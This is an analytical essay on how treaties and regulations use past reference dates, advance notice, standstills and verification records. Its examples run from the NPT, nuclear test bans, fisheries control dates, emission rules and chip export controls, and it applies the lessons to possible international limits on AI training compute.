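India had an advanced nuclear programme in the 1960s and refused to join a treaty that recognised a permanent group of nuclear powers. Nobody had published a cutoff date by the end of 1966, so India had no deadline to miss, and it was much further from a bomb than its leaders had claimed. It is therefore misleading to describe India as the country that just missed the cutoff, as people sometimes do.

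Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian programme, said on 4 October 1964 that India could build a bomb within eighteen months of deciding to. An American intelligence estimate issued on the day of China's test put the time at one to three years. In April 1965 Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri gave Bhabha formal approval to develop a nuclear explosive, officially for peaceful uses such as engineering. Bhabha set up a design group on 5 April. By Bhabha's estimate, India should have had a device by October 1966, nearly three months before the date the treaty later used.

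According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, India did not have enough plutonium for a single nuclear device until about 1969. Its plutonium came from a reactor called Cirus, which reached full power in October 1963, and was extracted from the reactor's spent fuel at a plant in Trombay. The plant began receiving fuel in mid-1964 but ran at a fraction of its capacity and had an explosion in its first months.

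The design work had stopped as well. Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966, and the new head of the programme, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear arms. In early June he halted the explosives study and had its papers confiscated. A new effort did not start until late 1967. So at the end of 1966, India had a working reactor and an unreliable extraction plant, but too little plutonium for a bomb and no official project to design one.

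This account comes from a secondary source that relies partly on later histories by Perkovich and Chengappa. The source contains at least one error: it records India as voting against the treaty at the United Nations in June 1968, but Timerbaev lists India among the abstentions. The plutonium estimate would have to be wrong by more than two years to change the conclusion, and even then India would have needed a finished design and a test.

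India is a more interesting test of the alternative, a reference date in the future. Suppose that the joint draft of August 1967 had promised nuclear status to any state that exploded a device before 1 January 1970, giving India twenty-eight months' notice. At the pace it chose, India first tested a device more than four years after that hypothetical deadline. But it restarted design work within a few months of the draft and had the plutonium for one device by about 1969, so it would have been close enough for a determined effort to affect whether it met the deadline. In the inequality from the previous section, p1 − p0 might therefore have been large, whereas with the actual date it was zero.

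We can only guess whether India would have rushed to test. Its new prime minister, Indira Gandhi, tended at first to share Sarabhai's view that nuclear weapons were useless without a defence system that India could not afford. But if there had been a deadline, the bomb's supporters in Delhi could have argued that India had to test before it or lose the chance for good, an argument they could not make under the real treaty.

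India tested a nuclear device in 1974 despite the past date. The date removed only the reward that the treaty itself might have offered for testing. India still had its other reasons, above all its defeat by China in the 1962 border war and China's own bomb.

### What the explosion test did

The treaty required a state to have exploded a nuclear device before the reference date, which settled cases that a date alone would have left in dispute. Israel is the clearest example. The Arms Control Association dates Israel's secret acquisition of the ability to build a nuclear device to about 1967. If the treaty had kept the American wording of 1966, which counted a state as nuclear if it controlled nuclear weapons, Israel might later have claimed that it met the definition just before the reference date. Other governments could have judged that claim only from Israel's own secret records for a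 few months around the date. Because Israel was not known to have carried out an explosion, the exact month in which it gained the ability to build a device did not matter under the treaty.

South Africa fails both tests. It built a few devices in the 1970s and 1980s but exploded none of them, and the date alone would have excluded it because it built them all too late. It gave them up and joined the treaty in the early 1990s as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which was close to one of the outcomes Shaker had considered far-fetched.

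In April 1967 Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a paper that treated a government's decision to build or otherwise possess a bomb as a better criterion than a test explosion. That would have identified when a state's intentions changed, which is arguably what other countries most want to know. But a decision may leave no evidence except papers in the state's own archives, and a government that wanted the status could forge them later. An explosion is much harder to fake, because other countries may detect the shock or collect the fallout.

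Shaker points out, however, that a state could in theory have exploded a device secretly before 1967 and announced it afterwards to claim nuclear-weapon state status. One delegate dealt with this by reading the definition as a closed list of the five powers then known to have tested, rather than as a general rule.

The treaty's definition covers a nuclear weapon "or other nuclear explosive device", so how a state describes a device's purpose makes no difference. Brazil and India argued that countries should remain free to make nuclear explosives for canals, dams and oil fields, and Brazil proposed amendments, including changes to the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. The United States and the Soviet Union refused because the same device could serve as a bomb. A similar rule for AI would count a large training run whether the developer called it a product or an experiment.

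If the treaty had set a future date, a state with an untested bomb would have had to explode it to qualify, so the treaty would have encouraged the tests that other governments wanted to stop. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a nuclear explosion is the public release of a model, since outsiders can see when it happened. A rule that gave status to everyone who released a model above some level by next December would push developers to release before finishing their safety checks. A cutoff of last December would not. A past date therefore lets drafters use the most visible act as the criterion, even if encouraging that act would be dangerous.

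### Control dates in American fisheries

American fisheries managers use a weaker form of the same device. In federal waters, regional councils develop the rules for each fishery, and the National Marine Fisheries Service approves and implements them. A council may take years to decide whether to limit the number of boats or divide the catch into quotas. Boat owners know that quotas often depend on past catches, so as soon as the discussion begins, they have a reason to enter the fishery and build a record, even if fishing there is not otherwise worthwhile.

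To discourage a rush into the fishery, the agency publishes a notice with a control date. It warns that anyone who enters after that date may not be guaranteed a place, and that later catches may not count towards quotas. The control date is usually close to the day of the notice, so owners have little or no time to get in first. The council can then take as long as it needs to write the rule.

The NPT's drafters published the 1967 date and the terms together, months after the date had passed. A council publishes a control date first and works out the terms afterwards, which reduces the risk of a race during the negotiations. But unlike the NPT date, a control date isn't binding, and the council may later choose another date, give some credit for recent catches, or drop the plan.

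How well a control date deters entry depends heavily on whether boat owners believe it, as an invented example shows. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a council will introduce quotas. If late entry counts, entering now would raise the owner's chance of qualifying by 80 percentage points. A quota would be worth $200,000, and entering early would cost $30,000. Without a control date, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $80,000, so the owner enters. If a control date persuades the owner that there is only a 20 per cent chance of late entry counting, the gain falls to $16,000 and the owner stays out. If the council has abandoned earlier control dates and the owner puts that chance at 50 per cent, the gain is $40,000 and the owner enters. In this example, the control date deters the owner only if the owner puts the chance of late entry counting below 37.5 per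 cent.

It is unclear how much speculative entry control dates have prevented. Counting new boats before and after a notice does not settle this, because fish prices, fuel costs and catches in neighbouring waters also change. Councils are also most likely to issue a notice when entry is already rising fast, and it might have slowed anyway. A convincing study would compare similar fisheries with and without a notice, and would check whether owners expected the council to keep to its date. It would also have to look at boats already in the fishery, because their owners can still catch more before the final rule is set, in the hope that it will count those years too.

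The idea could still help with AI, where governments are a long way from agreeing on terms. The United States and China could jointly announce that training runs begun, or chips acquired, after the day of the announcement may not count towards any later allowance. They could do this before agreeing on the size of the allowance, or even on whether to have one. Developers would doubt the announcement if either government clearly favoured a developer that would gain from a later date. A warning from one government alone would be less credible, because the other could refuse to sign an agreement unless the date was changed.

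### Which records could prove an AI developer's position

The five nuclear powers' first tests were public knowledge by 1967, so the treaty's drafters did not need to ask for proof. An AI training run involves no such public event. It takes place inside a data centre and may last for months, and the developer need not tell anyone how large it was. Drafters who want a past date for AI must first decide what had to have happened by that date, then find records from the time that can show it.

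If a developer had completed 40 per cent of a planned 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run by the reference date, counting only finished runs would give it no credit for that run. Counting the operations performed by that date would credit it with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and counting every run that had started would credit it with the full 3 × 10²⁶. The last rule is the easiest to abuse, because a developer could claim that a small job already under way was the beginning of a huge one. Counting only finished runs more closely matches the NPT's requirement that a state had both built and exploded its device.

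Different records could then support or undermine a claim.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of a model | That the model existed by that day | Does not reveal the compute used |
| Chip sales, shipping and customs records | How many chips a buyer received | Chips may be resold, smuggled or left idle |
| Cloud provider's bills | How much computing a customer rented | Misses developers that own their data centres |
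| Electricity bills | The most a site could have computed | Do not separate training from other work |
| Training logs and saved copies of the model | The size and dates of a particular run | The developer holds them and could alter them |

The developer holds the most direct evidence, while suppliers and utilities hold evidence that is less specific but harder to fake and still good for exposing exaggeration. Suppose that a data centre drew 100 megawatts for the 90 days before the reference date, that each chip with its share of cooling and networking used 1.4 kilowatts, and that each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The site could have run about 71,000 chips and performed about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The electricity bill would therefore rule out a claim to have trained a model of 10²⁷ FLOP at that site in those 90 days, although it would not prove that the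 developer trained one of 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP there.

The records a drafter needs depend on whether developers would want to overstate or understate their past runs. If a large past run earns a privilege or a bigger quota, developers will exaggerate, and the most useful records are those that limit how much computing they could have done, such as electricity bills and chip deliveries. If a large past run brings extra duties, they will understate. An inspector would then need evidence of the least they had done, such as released models and internal logs, though a developer might have deleted the logs.

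A company or government might announce, a year after the reference date, that it had privately trained a qualifying model before that date, a case that closely resembles Shaker's secret explosion. Drafters can guard against this by putting the burden of proof on whoever claims the status and allowing only a short period for claims. They could also name the qualifying developers in an annex. This would settle who qualifies, but it would make the choice of winners obvious, and developers left off the list would object more strongly than they would to a general rule that happened to exclude them.

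Governments could improve the evidence now, without choosing a date, by asking each large developer to deposit a digital fingerprint of its training logs with an independent body every month. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and altering the file changes the string. It reveals nothing about the contents, so the developer could keep its logs secret unless it later wanted to make a claim. The fingerprint would show that the logs had not changed since the deposit, but not that they were accurate to begin with, so an inspector would still have to compare them with the chip and power records.

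Proving a state's position is harder. A government can add up what its companies declare, but a military or intelligence programme may use chips that never appear in commercial records, and its electricity bills may be secret. A rival would have to rely on export records, satellite images of data centres and its own intelligence. Those sources might reveal a very large site, but they are much less likely to show what it was computing on a particular day two years earlier.

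## Limits announced in advance and what happens before they take effect

A past reference date can settle who holds a status, but most agreements also limit what people may do from then on. Those limits have to start at a future date, because governments need time to ratify a treaty, write regulations and organise inspections. In the meantime, people can rush to act before the limits apply, or stock up.

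Activity often rises between the announcement of a limit and the date it takes effect, although some of it would have happened anyway. The deadline is the more likely cause if the pace picks up as the date approaches, the increase is mostly in the activity that the limit will forbid, and a slump follows. Notice in the main cases ranged from ten weeks to six years.

| Limit | Announced | Took effect | Notice |
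|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear test moratorium | 22 August 1958 | 31 October 1958 | 70 days |
| 150-kiloton limit on underground tests | 3 July 1974 | 31 March 1976 | Almost 21 months |
| US emission standards for new truck engines | January 2001 | January 2007 | 6 years |
| Developing countries' baseline for HCFCs | September 2007 | Counting began January 2009 | 15 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | July 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Nearly 13 months |
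| US "AI diffusion" rule on chip exports | January 2025 | Due on 15 May 2025 | 4 months |

### Nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear testing on 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest test series until then. On 22 August President Eisenhower said the United States would suspend testing for a year once negotiations on a ban began at the end of October.

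American laboratories carried out 37 tests in Nevada before the deadline, and the pace increased as it approached. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* lists eight tests from 12 to 30 September, twelve in the first three weeks of October, and seventeen in the nine days from 22 to 30 October. Four of them took place on the last day.

All 37 explosions were small, with a combined yield of 45.8 kilotons. About half were safety tests, which checked that an accident could not set off a nuclear explosion. At least ten tests in the series concerned a single warhead component. The component failed a safety test on 12 September and failed again on 17 and 21 September. Full-power versions fizzled on 29 September and 13 October before one worked on 22 October. A mock-up of a different weapon fizzled on 29 October, and the Livermore laboratory fired a similar one successfully the next day.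 With more time, engineers would presumably have studied each failure longer before trying again.

The deadline explains only part of the testing in 1958. The United States carried out 77 tests that year, more than in its three previous record years combined, but 35 of them belonged to a Pacific series that had begun in April. Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the burst partly to the coming moratorium and partly to an arms race that was already accelerating. Even the Nevada series was probably in preparation before Eisenhower spoke, because its first device exploded only three weeks later, at the bottom of a 146-metre shaft. The best evidence for a rush is that the laboratories tested more than four times as often in the last nine days of the series as they had in September.

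The Soviet increase looks even sharper but is harder to interpret. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports 24 atmospheric tests at this Arctic site between February and October 1958, up from two in 1957. But the Soviet Union chose the site for large atmospheric tests only in the summer of 1957, so the 1957 count covers a few weeks. Some of the 1958 tests also took place before the end of March, when nobody had yet set the October date. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, after the American moratorium had begun.

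A similar burst came before the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The United States carried out 96 tests in 1962, its highest annual total. Between August and December that year, the Soviet Union exploded 35 devices in the atmosphere at Novaya Zemlya, with a combined yield of 132.7 megatons. Khalturin and colleagues report that Soviet crews had started digging tunnels there for underground tests, but the authorities halted most of this work while they completed the atmospheric programme. The digging resumed in August 1963, just before the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union had shifted effort from underground tests, which would remain legal, to atmospheric tests, which would not, and this is difficult to explain unless it expected the ban. However, the two governments were also responding to each other after the Soviet Union ended the earlier moratorium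 in 1961.

### Large explosions before the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the treaty was signed, so both countries had time to carry out larger tests first.

Published yield estimates put eleven American tests above the limit between 28 October 1975 and 17 March 1976, seven of them in the last six weeks. Timerbaev's *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) cites press figures showing seven American tests of that size in the whole of 1969 to 1973. Two of the eleven had an estimated yield of 160 kilotons, so they may have been below the limit, and the press figures may be incomplete. But a small error in either count would not remove a difference this large.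 In the next American series, which began in October 1976, the largest explosion was about 140 kilotons.

At least six of the eleven tests seem to have involved one new bomb, the B77. The laboratories would probably have wanted to test it at high yield anyway, so the deadline may have affected when these tests took place more than whether they did. The timing was what mattered for the treaty, because a design the laboratories had proved by March 1976 remained available afterwards.

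The Soviet record shows less sign of a rush. The two largest underground explosions at Novaya Zemlya, of about 4.2 and 3.5 megatons, took place in September and October 1973, before the treaty was signed. Between August 1975 and the deadline, the Soviet Union carried out four tests there, compared with one or two a year in most years, but none had a yield close to those of 1973. Khalturin and colleagues calculate that the average yield at the site fell from about 1.19 megatons before the limit to about 100 kilotons after it. This drop shows that the limit had a large effect on later tests, but it is little evidence for or against a rush, because the earlier average covers every underground test there since 1964.

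Timerbaev, who took part in the negotiations, offers an explanation for the Soviet pattern. He writes that the idea of a threshold arose after both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads, by the early 1970s, and had much less need for very large tests. When governments accept a limit because they have nearly finished with an activity, they have little reason to rush, but the limit also does little to restrain them. The American tests of early 1976 suggest that his account fits the Soviet side better than the American.

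The negotiations also gave the laboratories little to react to before signature. The delegations wrote the text in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank, and Nixon and Brezhnev filled it in at their summit. The American military had wanted a limit of 600 kilotons, according to a former White House official whose account Timerbaev recorded, while Soviet agencies had wanted permission for a few explosions of a megaton or more each year. In June 1974 the laboratories could not know which tests would become illegal. But they then had 21 months to carry out those tests, so the speed and secrecy of the talks did little to prevent them.

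### France, China and India around the test ban of 1996

In May 1995, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely and agreed on disarmament goals that included completing a ban on all nuclear tests. China tested a device four days later. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, ended the testing moratorium France had observed since 1992 and announced a final series of eight tests, after which France would sign the ban. France carried out six of them between September 1995 and January 1996.

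The French series is an unusually clear case of a deadline effect, because Chirac announced the last tests together with France's intention to sign. France wanted to finish validating a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. But part of the series was work that French scientists would have done years earlier if the moratorium had not interrupted their programme.

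China's tests show no comparable jump. It carried out two in 1992, one in 1993, and two in each of 1994, 1995 and 1996. The last was on 29 July 1996, and China announced a moratorium beginning the next day. The approaching ban may explain why China kept testing when other nuclear powers had stopped, and it almost certainly explains why the programme ended when it did, but the annual numbers give no reason to think that it made China test more often. The National Security Archive notes that both countries signed the treaty in 1996, although China has not ratified it.

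India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and some analysts argue that the test ban treaty influenced the timing. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it. If it was not in force three years later, the countries that had ratified it could meet to consider how to speed up ratification. Indian officials could therefore expect pressure to increase from September 1999. On this argument, India had to test before it became too difficult to refuse to sign.

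India's earlier actions offer some support for this. India prepared to test in late 1995, while negotiators in Geneva were working on the treaty, but stopped after American satellites spotted the preparations and Washington objected. The timing is consistent with India wanting to test before the treaty restricted it. But there are other possible explanations for the 1998 tests. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had promised to make India an openly nuclear power, won office in March 1998, and Pakistan tested a new medium-range missile in April.

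India had also refused to sign, so the treaty placed no legal limit on it and could not enter into force without its consent. But India was losing the political freedom to test without unacceptable consequences. The test ban probably strengthened the case for acting soon, but the evidence does not show that India would otherwise have waited. The case is a reminder to drafters that a country can react to an agreement it has not joined. According to the Arms Control Association, the treaty is still not in force because several of the required countries have not ratified it.

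### Truck purchases and refrigerants

Companies respond to announced limits too, and the records of their purchases and sales are usually better than those of nuclear programmes. In January 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency published much stricter emission standards for heavy diesel engines, starting with the 2007 model year. Meeting them added thousands of dollars to the price of a truck, and haulage companies worried that the new engines would be unreliable. Many bought trucks with the old engines while these were still available.

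Americans bought about 253,000 of the heaviest class of truck in 2005, 284,000 in 2006 and 151,000 in 2007. This pattern is consistent with companies bringing purchases forward, but early buying cannot explain the whole fall. Even if the additional 31,000 trucks sold in 2006 had all been brought forward from 2007, sales in 2007 would otherwise have been only about 182,000, far below the 2005 figure. The housing slump had begun to reduce demand for freight by then.

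That calculation uses 2005 as its baseline, but sales that year were the highest for several years, and without the new standards they might have started to fall in 2006. If so, companies brought forward more than 31,000 purchases. Monthly data help separate the effect of the standards from that of the freight cycle. Sales were strong up to the end of 2006 and dropped sharply early in 2007, and the freight business would not turn at exactly the moment an engine standard changed.

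Companies had six years' notice but did not buy extra trucks for all of that time, because a truck bought in 2002 would have been half worn out by 2007. They had little reason to act until the last year or so. AI chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, which should limit how early a buyer stocks up.

HCFCs, a group of refrigerants used in air conditioners and refrigerators, damage the ozone layer. In September 2007 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed that developing countries would freeze their production and consumption of HCFCs in 2013 at a baseline equal to the average for 2009 and 2010. Those countries would then make cuts from the baseline in 2015, 2020, 2025 and 2030.

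An additional tonne made in 2009 would raise a country's baseline by half a tonne. The country could then make an extra half tonne in each of 2013 and 2014, an extra 0.45 tonnes a year for five years after the first cut of 10 per cent, and smaller extra amounts after the cuts of 35 and 67.5 per cent. These extra amounts would total about 5.7 tonnes by the end of 2029. A country that expected to need its full allowance therefore had a strong incentive to produce more in the baseline years.

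It is much less certain how far countries acted on this incentive. In China, by far the largest producer, output of the most common HCFC rose from 2009 to 2010, as would be expected if producers were responding to it. But output had been rising for years as people bought air conditioners, and it kept rising in 2011 and 2012, when extra output no longer affected the baseline. Some of the output was used as raw material for plastics, a use the limits do not cover. A recession also affected demand in 2009. The totals are consistent with some inflation of the baseline, but they do not establish how much.

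Evidence of such behaviour is stronger for HFCs, the chemicals that replaced HCFCs. China's HFC baseline depended largely on the years 2020 to 2022. Chinese manufacturers expected the government to divide the national quota according to past output, so they expanded production and sometimes sold at a loss to secure a larger share. A country may have reasons both for and against inflating its baseline, but a company competing for a share of a fixed national quota has a much simpler incentive to produce more.

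The HCFC negotiators had improved the rule. The previous schedule used 2015 as the reference year, which would have left eight years to build up production. A baseline from before 2007 would have removed the incentive to do so, but it would also have held developing countries to their output from an earlier, poorer period, which they would have been unlikely to accept.

### Chips and chipmaking tools before US export controls

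The closest AI parallel is China's buying of advanced chips and chipmaking machines before the United States restricted their export. Washington introduced broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each round made the next one easier to predict.

Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to about $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024. Some of this was clearly stockpiling, but China was also subsidising new factories for older types of chip, many of which the controls did not target. The annual totals do not separate stockpiling from spending on these factories.

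A surge in deliveries before a limit takes effect can come from orders placed before the limit was announced. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates the market for the machines that print circuits on chips. In March 2023 the Netherlands announced that it would require licences for more of these machines, and the requirement took effect on 1 September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of that year to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said that most of the machines filled orders from 2022 or earlier, which it had been slow to deliver because total demand exceeded what it could make. Customers may have placed some of those orders to stock up because they expected restrictions. But if ASML's account is right, the delivery dates are poor evidence of when the buyers decided.

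Orders for AI chips can overstate how many chips buyers obtain before a limit takes effect. In August 2023, press reports said that China's leading internet companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly out of fear of new controls. About $1 billion worth was due that year and $4 billion in 2024. The United States banned the export of those chips in October, so most of the order could not arrive as planned. A drafter who wants to know how far buyers have undermined a limit should therefore count deliveries rather than orders.

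The United States later restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed in 2023 to comply with the controls. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the government did so in a letter to Nvidia on 9 April 2025. Nvidia reported about $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended later that month, and nearly all of them must have come before the letter. Chinese demand had risen early that year as companies widely adopted DeepSeek's models, so fear of a ban was again only one reason to buy.

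Rhodium Group concludes that China was able to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, because the United States was slow to close gaps in its controls. The United States introduced controls on this memory in December 2024, more than a year after the gap had become obvious to buyers. There is no official count of how much China held when the controls took effect.

Supplies obtained before a limit takes effect, or by evading it, can weaken it for years. Rhodium notes that DeepSeek trained the model that startled American observers in early 2025 on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make that year ranged from 200,000 to 700,000 or more, and the higher ones counted components it had obtained from Taiwan through other companies. Huawei was evading a limit rather than stocking up before a deadline,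 but both practices leave the other side unsure how much computing power a rival will have once a limit applies.

Buyers may also rush to beat a limit that never takes effect. The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have capped chip exports to most countries from 15 May. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that a large middle group of countries could each have received the equivalent of up to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many with a government agreement. A week before the deadline, it was unclear whether the rule would survive, and the Trump administration dropped it days later. No published data show whether countries in the middle group stocked up first. Many buyers expected a repeal and were also waiting for scarce chips, so they had less reason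 to rush and were less able to.

### The EU deadline and the pacing proposals of 2026

The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. They include technical documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, risk assessment. Models already on the market by that date received two more years to comply, which gave developers a reason to hurry releases, but there is no public evidence that any did.

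Several models appeared in July 2025, as in most months of that year. OpenAI published two open-weight models on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August, just after the deadline. If OpenAI had had much to gain from the easier terms, it could presumably have released at least one of these a week earlier. The benefit of releasing before the deadline was small because the European Commission could not impose fines under these rules until August 2026 and any major successor model would have to comply from the start. This case is therefore weak evidence about how developers would respond to a deadline that determined who could train frontier models at all.

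There is also no public evidence that the pacing proposals of September 2026 led anyone to speed up, and Anthropic delayed its next training run, as described earlier. But the proposals set no reference date and promised no advantage to whoever was ahead on a given day, so developers had little reason to rush. The proposals are also only three months old. A developer that reacted by ordering more chips or starting a run early would probably not announce the reason, and outsiders might not see the resulting model until well into 2027. The lack of visible acceleration is therefore mildly reassuring about these proposals, but a drafter can learn very little from it about a binding limit with a date attached.

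### Immediate effect and short notice

The simplest remedy is to give no notice. When the United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, the new rules were due to take effect in 30 days. Six days later, the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its most important chips applied immediately, which removed most of the time it had to ship them. The H20 letter of April 2025 also took effect immediately.

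Imposing a limit without warning works best for one government acting alone. It can prepare a rule in private, while a treaty requires talks between governments, drafts that circulate among officials, and usually a vote in a legislature. Companies can learn of the planned limit and act on it long before the treaty is signed. Even the American controls surprised buyers only by their exact date, since the industry expected further restrictions.

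Immediate effect also causes problems. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips and components it could no longer sell as planned. The government has no chance to hear about mistakes before the rule applies, and it may reverse itself. By July 2025 the administration had told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20, and Rhodium Group notes that it had still not issued a formal rule to back up the letter. For AI training, a sudden limit could stop a run halfway through, wasting the electricity and chip time already used. A drafter could let runs in progress finish under inspection, but would then need a way to prevent developers from starting nominal runs just to qualify.

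Short notice is a compromise, and its value depends on how quickly people can do what the limit will forbid. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country normally buys 10,000 AI chips a month and suppliers could deliver at most 15,000. With three months' notice, it could stockpile an extra 15,000 chips, or six weeks' normal supply. With a year's notice, it could stockpile an extra 60,000, or six months' supply. Cutting the notice reduces the stockpile in proportion, as long as suppliers are already working near capacity.

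Even a few weeks' notice may be too long if everything needed for the restricted activity is already in place. The American laboratories carried out 37 tests in 70 days because they had devices, shafts and crews ready. Likewise, a developer with a finished data centre could start a large training run within days of an announcement, but could not build a new data centre in that time. Sixty days' notice would therefore suit a limit on new construction much better than a limit on training runs. A limit on training runs should take effect on the day of signature if possible.

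### Applying a limit before ratification

Under provisional application, governments that sign a treaty agree to apply some or all of it before ratification is complete. This gives parties less time to stock up, and it does not require the legislature to act at once.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for many years, and it did not enter into force until December 1990. But *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, records that in 1976 each country separately announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime. These parallel political statements were less formal than provisional application, yet the limit governed testing for almost fifteen years before the treaty took effect. At Novaya Zemlya, most underground tests in the decade before March 1976 registered a seismic magnitude above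 6.0, but none did afterward.

The two countries applied only part of the treaty early. To estimate an explosion's yield from a distance, scientists need to know the type of rock around it, because the same explosion produces a stronger signal in granite than in softer rock. The treaty's protocol therefore required each side to share geological data about its test sites and details of past explosions for calibration. According to Timerbaev, this exchange was to take place at ratification. So for almost fifteen years both sides observed a limit without the data meant to help them check it, and American officials argued repeatedly about whether the Soviet Union was complying.

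Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this by applying the declarations and inspections provisionally, either with the cap or before it. This would be politically difficult because a government would have to open its companies' data centres to foreign inspectors before its legislature had approved the treaty, and some governments would lack the legal power to do so. Parties can also usually leave a provisional arrangement at short notice, so a state that fears being overtaken may doubt that it will last.

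Starting the limit in 1974 rather than 1976 would have prevented the burst of American tests in early 1976. It might also have prevented the treaty, if the American military accepted 150 kilotons only because it had time to finish testing the new bomb. The sources cited here are not enough to establish whether that was the reason. A drafter who faces the same demand could offer a fixed number of exceptions instead of a period with no limit. Allowing three large tests before a certain date would have let a laboratory complete its most important work, and the other side would have known the total in advance.

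### Standstills and how well governments keep them

A standstill is meant to limit what governments do before there is an agreement to apply. The ministers who launched the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations at Punta del Este in September 1986 included one in their declaration. Governments promised not to introduce trade restrictions that broke the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, not to use lawful restrictions beyond what a specific problem required, and not to take trade measures in a way that would improve their negotiating positions.

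The last promise was aimed at the brinkmanship that Beccherle and Tirole describe, in which a party makes matters worse beforehand to get a better deal. The promise was weak because governments rarely admit why they have raised a tariff, and almost any restriction can have a domestic justification. The ministers created a Surveillance Body to which governments could report suspected breaches, but it could not order anyone to withdraw a measure.

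Governments did not follow the standstill strictly. In October 1988 the United States imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on some Brazilian goods in a dispute over drug patents. At the start of 1989 the European Community banned imports of meat from cattle treated with hormones, and the United States retaliated with tariffs on European food. Each government defended its measures as responses to particular problems. Governments had also promised separately to remove existing measures that broke the rules, but they removed few.

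The standstill may have had some effect despite these breaches. There was no general return to protectionism during the negotiations, and officials who opposed a new restriction could point to the promise. But governments also had other reasons to avoid a trade war, and restrictions they considered and dropped left little public trace, so no one can say how much of the restraint came from the promise made at Punta del Este.

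Governments also improved their positions on paper. Under the eventual agreement, they converted farm import quotas into tariffs using prices from 1986 to 1988. That period had already passed, but governments did their own calculations, and many arrived at tariffs well above the protection their quotas had actually given. A standstill on conduct therefore also needs records that the parties have agreed on.

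The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 was a different kind of informal standstill, since it stopped the activity that negotiators hoped to ban. The Soviet Union ended it on 31 August 1961 and resumed testing the next day, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. Khalturin and colleagues report that during the pause it had built a test area at Novaya Zemlya for explosions of around 100 megatons. In the three months from September 1961, it carried out 24 atmospheric tests at the site, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Their combined yield was 86.2 megatons, more than five times the total for 1958.

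A promise not to test left the Soviet Union free to prepare. Similarly, a standstill on large training runs would let a developer continue to buy chips, build data centres and refine its methods, then start a much larger run on the day the standstill lapsed. Extending the standstill to new data centres would prevent most of this preparation, and data centres are easier to see from outside than training runs. It would also cost more, because companies would have to leave sites half built during negotiations.

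This is why the length of the talks matters. Ministers at Punta del Este planned to finish the talks in four years, but they took more than seven. Few AI companies would accept an open-ended freeze on construction, so a standstill would probably need an end date and a procedure for renewing it. If governments decide on renewal several months before the standstill expires, each can see whether the other intends to continue before deciding whether to prepare to resume construction.

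## Choosing what the trigger measures

How easily inspectors can check a limit matters for phase triggers as well as for standstills. What drafters choose to measure affects who can tell that a developer has crossed the threshold, how quickly a developer can reach it, and what the parties will argue about.

Whether developers rush to cross a threshold or bunch just below it depends mainly on whether crossing brings a privilege or duties, but what the trigger measures affects how easily they can do either.

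| Measure | Who can observe it | How fast it can rise | How developers can game it | Likely disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and its cloud provider | Weeks, with chips already in place | Start a large run early, or trim one to stay below | Which operations count |
| Chips held | Chipmakers, customs officials, satellites for big sites | Months to years | Stock up before the count | Rented chips, different types of chip |
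| Tested capability | The developer and any testers it admits | Days, if better software raises the score | Tune the model for the test, or hold it back | Tools, scoring, cheating |
| Revenue | Auditors and tax authorities | Usually years | Delay income or move it to another company | Which affiliates and income count |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that most proposals for international agreements use training compute as their measure. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and computing needs physical chips from a small number of suppliers. But outsiders can count chips much more easily than the operations in a particular training run.

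A developer that already has the chips can also cross a compute threshold quickly. Worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assume that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half that in practice. At this rate, 10,000 chips perform 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days, and 100,000 chips perform 10²⁶ in the same time.

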